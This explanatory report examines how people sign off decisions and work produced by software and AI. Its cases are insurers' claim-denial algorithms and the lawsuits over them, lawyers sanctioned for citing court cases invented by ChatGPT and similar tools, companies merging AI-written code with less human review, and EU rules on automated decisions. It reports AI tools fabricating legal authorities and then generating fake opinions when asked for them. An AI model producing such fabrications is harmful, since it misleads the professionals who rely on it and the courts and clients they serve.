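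The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company let the nH Predict algorithm override the judgement of patients' doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*.

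UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions and that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need.

The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that the company had pressured employees to follow the tool. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that those who missed it risked discipline.

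For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, an employee who allowed one extra day would miss it. If they applied it to an employee's average, someone with 50 such patients could allow ten extra days in total, and one patient with a slow-healing wound might use them all. This resembles the limit on overrides that Pokharel and colleagues modelled, except that the right number of extra days depends on how many patients turn out to need them.

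UnitedHealth's description and the reported target could both be accurate. Software designed as a guide can still in effect determine the outcome if employees expect to be punished for departing from it. A court would therefore need to see the staff's performance targets as well as the tool's instructions.

In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of Medicare Advantage insurers. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes its conclusion that the data suggested insurers were "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". The subcommittee could not rule on whether the insurers had broken the law.

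### A licence without control

The reports about both companies describe role misalignment. The medical director holds the licence the law requires, and her name goes on the refusal. Her employer decides how many cases she receives, what she sees about each patient and how it judges her work. She may have full authority to approve a claim but be unable to find out whether she should.

Productivity targets and conformity targets cause different problems. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. A productivity target like this can leave a doctor too little time to discover that the software is wrong. NaviHealth reportedly set a target for conformity with its software. An employee with plenty of time might discover that a patient needed another week of care and still face discipline for acting on it. Hiring more staff could solve the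 time problem but would not remove the threat of discipline.

A doctor's decision can also be affected by someone else's target. Suppose a case manager has a target of staying close to the algorithm's prediction, recommends ending a patient's care, and prepares the file for a medical director. The medical director may have no target of her own and may read every page, but if the case manager left out a physiotherapist's note because it favoured a longer stay, she will not learn that from the file.

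Conforming to a tool's predictions also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. If an insurer stops paying on day 17 because the tool predicted a 17-day stay, many patients will go home that day because they cannot afford to stay longer. The records will then show 17-day stays, as predicted. If the insurer later used those records to test or retrain the tool, it would be learning mostly from its own decisions.

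Employers have good reasons to measure speed and consistency. Patients wait while a slow reviewer works through her cases, and one case manager may routinely approve weeks of care that another would not. When an employee's decision differs greatly from the algorithm's prediction, a colleague could read the file and check her reasons, without the difference counting against her. Penalizing her for the difference would discourage her from using her own judgment.

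ProPublica named individual medical directors, but the lawsuits name the companies as defendants, so neither dispute is a simple case of a moral crumple zone. The medical director's signature seems to matter more as evidence that the insurer met a legal requirement than as a way of absorbing blame. The courts have begun to examine whether the insurers met that requirement.

### What the courts have decided

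The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the first detailed ruling on PxDx, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The ruling therefore did not establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each case.

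The plaintiffs' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to refuse claims. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, holding that the plans' wording plainly ruled out leaving the decision to an algorithm while a medical director merely "pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician, or another competent licensed professional, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of that law too, since doctors could not oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds a case.

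Cigna won other parts of the ruling. A company medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three offered no evidence against this, so the judge accepted that Cigna had never used PxDx to review their claims. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' demands for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments, but he let them try again. The surviving challenge concerned how Cigna reached its decisions.

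In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing lists two remaining plaintiffs and a trial date of 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people.

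In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue their claims that the company had broken the terms of its own coverage documents (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Those documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026).

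On 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a broad set of internal records. They include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let the company amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a price set through a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made the refusals or whether they were wrong.

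Both lawsuits have survived partly because the insurers promised in writing that clinicians would decide. A statutory requirement gives patients firmer protection, because an insurer could remove its promise from next year's documents.

### What successful appeals prove

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, and the other 9,980 refusals would go unreviewed.

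The same problem affects figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers, which refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if all the unchallenged refusals were right, to about 98 per cent, if they were all wrong. Researchers faced almost the same range when they tried to grade bail judges without knowing how detained defendants would have behaved.

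Patients with strong cases or determined doctors have more reason to appeal, so the refusals that patients don't appeal may be wrong less often. But some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal, or do not know that they can.

An insurer may reverse a refusal because the patient's doctor sent in a missing record, or because a small claim is not worth contesting, so a reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. A failed appeal also does not prove that the refusal was correct, since van Terheyden lost his first appeal and won his second.

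Appeal rates are even weaker evidence of whether software caused the problem. Federal investigators found that about 95 per cent of appealed refusals of stays in skilled nursing facilities ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent among requests that naviHealth processed. Both rates are alarming, but the small difference between them does not isolate the effect of nH Predict.

The rates give an insurer and its regulator a strong reason to look further. Either could have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, which would measure mistakes among patients missing from the current figures. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so a company that waited for complaints would learn little about the other 95 per cent.

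### New rules in California and Medicare Advantage

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. A tool used in the process may not base its determination solely on group data, and regulators may inspect the tool.

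The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as artificial intelligence, so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling its system simple matching. It also describes what the professional must consider, which the older California rule quoted in the Cigna ruling did not. But it sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and a regulator would have to find out whether a doctor had considered the patient's history. Federal law also exempts many employer plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the claims.

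The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates Medicare Advantage insurers. Since January 2024, these insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria more closely, and a professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal made on medical grounds. In guidance issued that February, CMS allowed insurers to use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but not to end the patient's care based on that prediction alone. Insurers must look at the patient's current condition.

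This guidance addresses the kind of use alleged in the UnitedHealth case, although it was issued after Lokken's care. Violations would be hard to prove, because a case manager who knows the predicted date and faces discipline for missing it can usually find something in a patient's condition to support that date. To enforce the rule, CMS would have to examine the insurer's targets as well as the reasons in individual files.

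### Paying companies from what they save

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year trial of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, six technology companies use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain.

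CMS had reason to examine some of these treatments. Medicare's average payment for skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by the health research organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for 83 per cent of spending on the services that WISeR covers.

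The companies receive a percentage of what Medicare saves by not paying for care. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that CMS will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalties should discourage careless refusals, but a penalty based on appeals is weak if patients and doctors seldom appeal. Paying a company for each correctly reviewed request, whatever the result, would not give it the same reason to prefer refusal.

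Only an appropriately licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare refuse payment. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that this is enough, because clinicians with heavy workloads may defer to the AI. The clinician also works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays less. The licensing requirement does not remove that conflict of interest or limit how many requests she has to review in an hour.

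Cohere Health, the company reviewing requests in Texas, says its technology automates approvals and is never used to refuse care. This division of work would be sensible if clinicians carefully examined every request the software did not approve. But Cigna described PxDx in a similar way, and the complaints about PxDx concern the cases it did not approve. In Texas, officials estimated that doctors won approval on their first try for only 62 per cent of requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

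Patients faced delays in the first months. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drove to the city for his usual spinal injection and learned that he now needed approval. He had to make a second trip and spent ten hours on the road in all. The head of the CMS centre running the trial told reporters that it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

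Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett have since compared the six states with the rest of the country before the trial and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that use of the spinal injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the earlier level, and use of the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget adds that the researchers saw no significant change in services that did not need approval, which strengthens the case that WISeR caused the fall.

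The results do not distinguish refusals from delays, or from doctors' decisions not to apply. Neprash said the researchers also cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. WISeR's payment formula depends on that distinction, because a company is supposed to earn money only by preventing care that patients did not need.

CMS has at least begun to question the companies, though the public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the trial. The roughly 1,800 pages it received show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, including slow responses and technical failures.

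## Lawyers and software engineers who sign off work written by AI

Insurers' medical directors reportedly signed refusals faster than anyone could read a patient's file. Lawyers and software engineers face a related problem when they have to approve legal arguments or code written by AI. Someone given a risk score plainly still has a decision to make, but a generated document looks finished, and its approver can easily mistake neat formatting for careful work.

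Lawyers and software engineers both sign off work written by AI, but they are held accountable for it differently. A lawyer who cites a court decision that the AI invented may have to explain the error to a judge, in public and by name. An engineer who approves faulty code usually answers only to her employer, if anyone traces the fault to her.

### What a lawyer's signature promises

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A chatbot can invent convincing decisions because citations follow a fixed format that is easy to imitate. No lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers can only find out whether a citation is real by checking it, as the French lawyer Damien Charlotin told AFP in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

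Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries and that either existing law supports her arguments or she has a serious case for changing it.

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first prominent case to apply this duty to AI. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over an injury, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find several of the decisions cited in the brief. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce them, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, and LoDuca filed the text it generated. The two men began to admit the truth only after the judge ordered one of them to explain why he should not be sanctioned, according to the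 ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, including LoDuca, who had signed the brief but had not done the research.

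### Supervisors, trainees and a paralegal

Two years later, the High Court of Justice, in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), set out the duty for England and Wales. The court heard two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister acting for a man who needed emergency housing had cited five decisions that do not exist. In the other, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim had filed legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of its 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One of these was attributed to another judge, who had received the papers.

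The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official database of judgments, before relying on them. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, just as she is responsible for a trainee's work. A court can publicly criticise a lawyer who breaches this duty, order her to pay the other side's costs or refer her to the profession's regulator. If she knowingly presents false material, it can imprison her for contempt for up to two years.

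The trainee denied using AI. The court thought that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and that either would be contempt. It did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the court could not use them to examine the people who had trained and supervised her and given her the work. She said that nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers (the barristers' shared office) disputed. The court asked her regulator to investigate both her conduct and her supervision.

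The court also said that heads of chambers and managing partners of law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands these duties, and that in future cases it will ask whether they did. Professional bodies had already published many warnings about AI, but the judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough. Few of the forums in the earlier cases asked such questions of the people who set a professional's working conditions.

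A paralegal in the case might also have become a moral crumple zone, blamed for what her colleagues had done, if internal emails had not come to light. When the council's lawyers pointed out the fake citations, she sent them an email dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". The first judge could see only that she appeared to have written it. The internal emails later showed that the trainee had drafted the text and that the paralegal's supervisor, a solicitor, had told her to send it after changing "I" to "we". The High Court of Justice found her blameless and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

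### When each lawyer expects another to check

A personal duty is harder to apply when several lawyers work on one document. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She said she knew other partners would review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cases. The other side found fourteen places where the brief misstated what a cited case had decided.

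In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. The firm had earlier required its leadership and IT department to approve any use of AI in a brief. By the time of the case it had replaced this with a rule that the user must "meticulously review" the output. The new rule made the individual lawyer responsible for the review but required nobody else to check that she had done it. Several of the firm's lawyers, including this partner, had published articles warning about unverified AI.

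Courts sometimes treat lawyers who share a filing differently. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over one brief but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

### Counting the fake citations

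Damien Charlotin maintains the most widely cited count, a public database of court decisions. At the end of December 2025 it listed an estimated 712 cases, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

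Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough. The total therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Readers send in many of the cases, so part of the growth may come from better reporting.

The list also includes people who are not lawyers. Of the fifty most recent entries in a copy from May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Others concerned judges or arbitrators, and a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

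A separate count in Canada shows a similar rise. Law360 Canada (2026) reports seven decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. At that rate, there would be about 125 in a full year.

### Whether sanctions change behaviour

The rising totals suggest that sanctions have not solved the problem, but they cannot show whether sanctions help. To judge that, we would need the number of filings that involve AI, which nobody knows. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, and 100 contain fake cases. The next year they file 50,000, and 300 contain fake cases. The number of briefs with fake cases has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

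In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain himself, and his explanation contained another false citation. He then proposed another brief, which contained one more false citation. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client because of his conduct. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

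In another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his login to file documents that he had neither written nor reviewed. One still contained an AI tool's line introducing a "more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes how filings with invented cases continued after the court imposed a fine and restricted further motions.

These examples include only people whom sanctions failed to stop. A lawyer who began checking every citation after reading about *Mata v. Avianca* would not appear in any database, so the examples are not evidence of how common repeat offences are. Researchers could learn more by checking a random sample of filings from the same court before and after a well-publicised penalty.

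Penalties have grown. A federal court in Oregon imposed more than $100,000 on one lawyer in early 2026, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026). Licensing bodies have become involved too. In April 2026 California's State Bar announced disciplinary charges against two lawyers over fake citations, and its court approved measures against a third, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions* (2026). The charges were still unproven. One of the two lawyers charged had assured a judge that he had independently verified his brief, but later admitted that he could not confirm that one of the cases it cited existed.

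Larger penalties may do little about the reasons lawyers skip the check. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. They may have no colleague to read a draft and no subscription to a specialist legal database. A subscription alone would not be enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which 17 to 33 per cent of answers from specialist AI research tools contained invented or misstated material.

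### How engineers approve code

A software engineer usually submits a change to shared code as a "pull request", which shows colleagues the lines she wants to add or remove. A colleague reviews it and can ask questions, demand corrections or approve it. Merging the request adds the change to the main version of the code. If the change later causes trouble, someone can revert it by submitting another change that undoes it. After a review, at least one person besides the author should also understand the new code.

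In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer's monthly output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The median size of a pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

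He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main model estimates that monthly pull requests rose by about 46% (a change of 0.38 in the natural logarithm). Part of the increase was a jump when developers first used AI, but most of it built up as they used it more. AI may not account for the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the initial jump.

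### Three times the code for half as many more reviewers

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

The table converts the percentages into approximate counts. It starts with 100 pull requests from early 2025 and shows what happened to the 310 that replaced them.

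| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore reviewed far more code than before and commented on more of it. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Approvals without comment nearly tripled, and these are as hard to interpret as the "accepted" entry in the hypothetical caseworker's log.

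Reviewers did not seem to check AI-written code less strictly than other code. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive human review. After the announcement, they received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. Human review declined across the company's code in general, most of which AI was now writing.

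### What stable merge and revert rates can show

Despite all this, the company's usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers would probably have reverted more code if AI had been adding a lot that broke immediately. The figures are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim.

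The merge rate is a poor measure of how strictly reviewers judge code, because reviewers decide what to merge. If they become less strict, they may approve bad code they would once have rejected, and the merge rate will stay level or rise.

Reverts come after merging, so they are more informative, but their number can grow while the rate stays the same. If a hypothetical company merges 1,000 changes a month and later reverts 2 per cent of them, users encounter 20 bad changes. At 3,100 merges and the same rate, they encounter 62. At the real company, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, according to the model, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

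A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. A security weakness may go unnoticed for years, and working code that nobody understands may never be reverted, although it will slow down whoever has to alter it. He and his colleagues did look for quick repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. They could not tell whether the fixes concerned the same files as the original change.

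The stable rates have at least three possible explanations. Automated reviewers may catch as many serious faults as people did, human reviewers may never have caught many of them, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. The company could test this by having experienced engineers closely examine a random sample of changes merged with and without human review, and count the faults in each group.

### Review in public projects

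Many AI developers publish some of their code, which lets researchers check whether one company's experience is typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the code's author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. The rate for requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for it.

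Human review was least common for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", whose work showed strong signs of automation. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their requests, or about 40 per cent when the analysis included only projects that were active throughout. But in early 2024, before such tools were in use, people reviewed only about 50 per cent of this group's requests. The group already received less review than other contributors, and automation may have widened that gap.

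Other studies of public code disagree about how often AI-written changes escape review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that developers with little previous involvement in a project got such changes approved faster than core members did. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged, whether a person or an AI agent had written it. Part of the difference may be because the second study calculated a rate for each project before combining them, so that a few huge projects would not dominate the result.

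Projects that skip review seem to do so selectively. They merged 69 per cent of AI agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Tests check the code and do not usually run in the finished product, so a mistake in one may seem less dangerous. Reviewing tests less often is a sensible use of limited attention, provided that somebody notices when a faulty test fails to catch a faulty program.

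### Checking what others will challenge

People seem to check generated work more carefully when they expect someone to question it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in 2023 with 27 people who regularly used AI in their jobs at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviewees found drafting easy and said they spent their effort making a draft defensible before it went to a client.

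A sales and marketing lead said that even when an AI tool's answer seemed correct, they still had to find sources to "defend what it has outputted". The tool's links often led to error pages. At a Kenyan law firm, a librarian checked legislation against official publications, and a partner told staff to treat AI only as a starting point. Others used AI for drafts but looked up statistics and other facts elsewhere.

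Abdulhamid and colleagues call this "release work". Their participants described their own habits, so the study does not measure how often they actually checked, and it has no comparison group who expected no challenge. The Illinois partner's case also shows that expecting scrutiny is not always enough to make someone check. She knew an opponent and a judge would read the brief, but she expected her colleagues to read it first.

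A larger set of interviews suggests that people protect what they may have to defend and worry less about concealing how they worked. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) searched 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI system, for passages in which AI made it harder for others to judge something about a worker. When this concerned whether the work sounded like its author, or whether the author could stand behind it, workers resisted the effect in 344 cases and allowed it in 464. When it concerned effort, attention or uncertainty, they resisted it in 50 cases and allowed it in 822.

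One software developer said his colleagues shared their AI methods with each other but hid them from management. He had finished a task in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day for himself. Another worker had AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues then asked that worker for expert advice.

Van Nuenen and colleagues used a language model to classify the interviews. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the model's classifications well overall, but poorly on whether workers could stand behind their output, so the figures for that question are less reliable. The wider problem, whatever the exact figures, is that a tidy report is no longer evidence that its author thought about the subject, now that AI can write one. Disclosing that AI helped would not fix this, because it would not show whether anyone had read the result. Van Nuenen and colleagues recommend that employers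 specify which parts of a task people must do themselves, and who may check whether they did.

### A court for lawyers and an employer for engineers

Fabricated citations are unusually easy to expose. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look for them, a search can quickly show that a case does not exist, and the filing names someone whom the court can question under oath. Courts are much less able to see errors in other legal work. A badly worded clause in a contract drafted by AI may cause no dispute for years, and no opponent will be checking it in the meantime.

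A software fault is more like the contract, because customers may not notice it until months after the change that caused it. By then an AI tool has written the code, a developer has submitted it, an automated reviewer has examined it and a colleague may have approved it, all under a target that a manager set. Systems for storing code usually record who submitted and approved each change, so the company can often identify them. But most software engineers need no licence, and no equivalent of the State Bar can ask the colleague who approved the code what she checked. Customers and regulators usually deal with the company rather than with individual engineers.

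This arrangement may spare engineers some unfair blame. A licensing body that looked only at the name on an approval could punish a reviewer whose workload had doubled because of someone else's target. The English court's approach would be fairer, because the court also considers what supervisors did to make proper checking possible.

Employers can also impose consequences, but these do not always encourage careful review. He et al. mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. At the company they studied, the official measure of success counted merged pull requests but did not record who had read them, so an engineer who spent an afternoon finding a serious fault in a colleague's code would not have increased her own total.

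Late in the period, that company began to approve some changes automatically after only an automated review. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for the amount and depth of review as well as for output, and keep track of code that people no longer read. If such code later failed, the company could question whoever decided that it didn't need human review.

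## Laws that require a human in the decision

The software company could choose which code a person had to read, but organisations that decide on loans, jobs or benefits often have less freedom. Some laws require a human to take part in such decisions, and others impose extra duties if nobody does. Regulators therefore need a way to tell real involvement from rubber-stamping.

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A bank buys credit scores from an agency and normally refuses applicants who score below 50 out of 100. A translator who wants to borrow €12,000 scores 41, because the agency has wrongly linked her to two phone bills that the previous tenant of her flat never paid. Her application goes to Ruth, a loan officer, whose screen shows the score and a button marked "confirm refusal". Ruth handles 200 low-scoring applications a day, which gives her less than two and a half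 minutes for each, and she approved three of her last 1,000.

Karl does the same job at another branch but handles only 15 applications a day. He reads bank statements, phones applicants and can grant a loan without anyone else's approval. He approved 120 of the last 1,000 applications he handled.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their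 side and contest the decision. A bank might therefore be able to let software refuse an applicant and involve a human only if the applicant complained.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let the bank avoid the article by having Ruth click a button. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Karl meets that standard. Ruth has the authority, but she can consider little besides the score.

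If Karl carefully reads the translator's file and makes a bad decision, the translator cannot use Article 22 to contest it, because the decision was not solely automated. She would have had that right if the bank had fully automated the decision.

### When the score counts as the decision

It can also be unclear whether the bank or the credit agency made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. According to the judgment, a lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

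The CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's software calculated that probability automatically. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the referring German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

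Otherwise, neither company could have given OQ a full explanation. The bank had made the decision but generally would not know how the score had been calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, could say it had decided nothing. The court closed this accountability gap by making SCHUFA answer for the calculation it controlled.

Ruth's record closely resembles the one in the judgment. She followed the score in 997 of 1,000 cases, so the agency could hardly argue that she made the decisions herself just because she clicked. Karl is harder to classify because he refused 88 per cent of low-scoring applicants, and the CJEU set no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. A high rate of agreement could also be innocent, since a careful officer would nearly always agree with a score that was nearly always right. The test measures how much the score influences the outcome, which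 is only indirect evidence of whether anyone thought about the case.

Other scoring companies may dispute how much their scores influence their own customers' decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of the score's influence. The CJEU also left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

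The translator benefits mainly from being able to ask the agency for meaningful information about the logic behind her score, which might lead her to the unpaid phone bills. In 2025 the CJEU strengthened this right in a case against the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, after a phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract. The court held that a company must explain in an understandable way how it used the person's data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

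### The AI Act and its later deadlines

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the developer of a high-risk AI system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). These duties apply whether or not anyone complains. The uses that the Act classes as high-risk include assessing people's creditworthiness.

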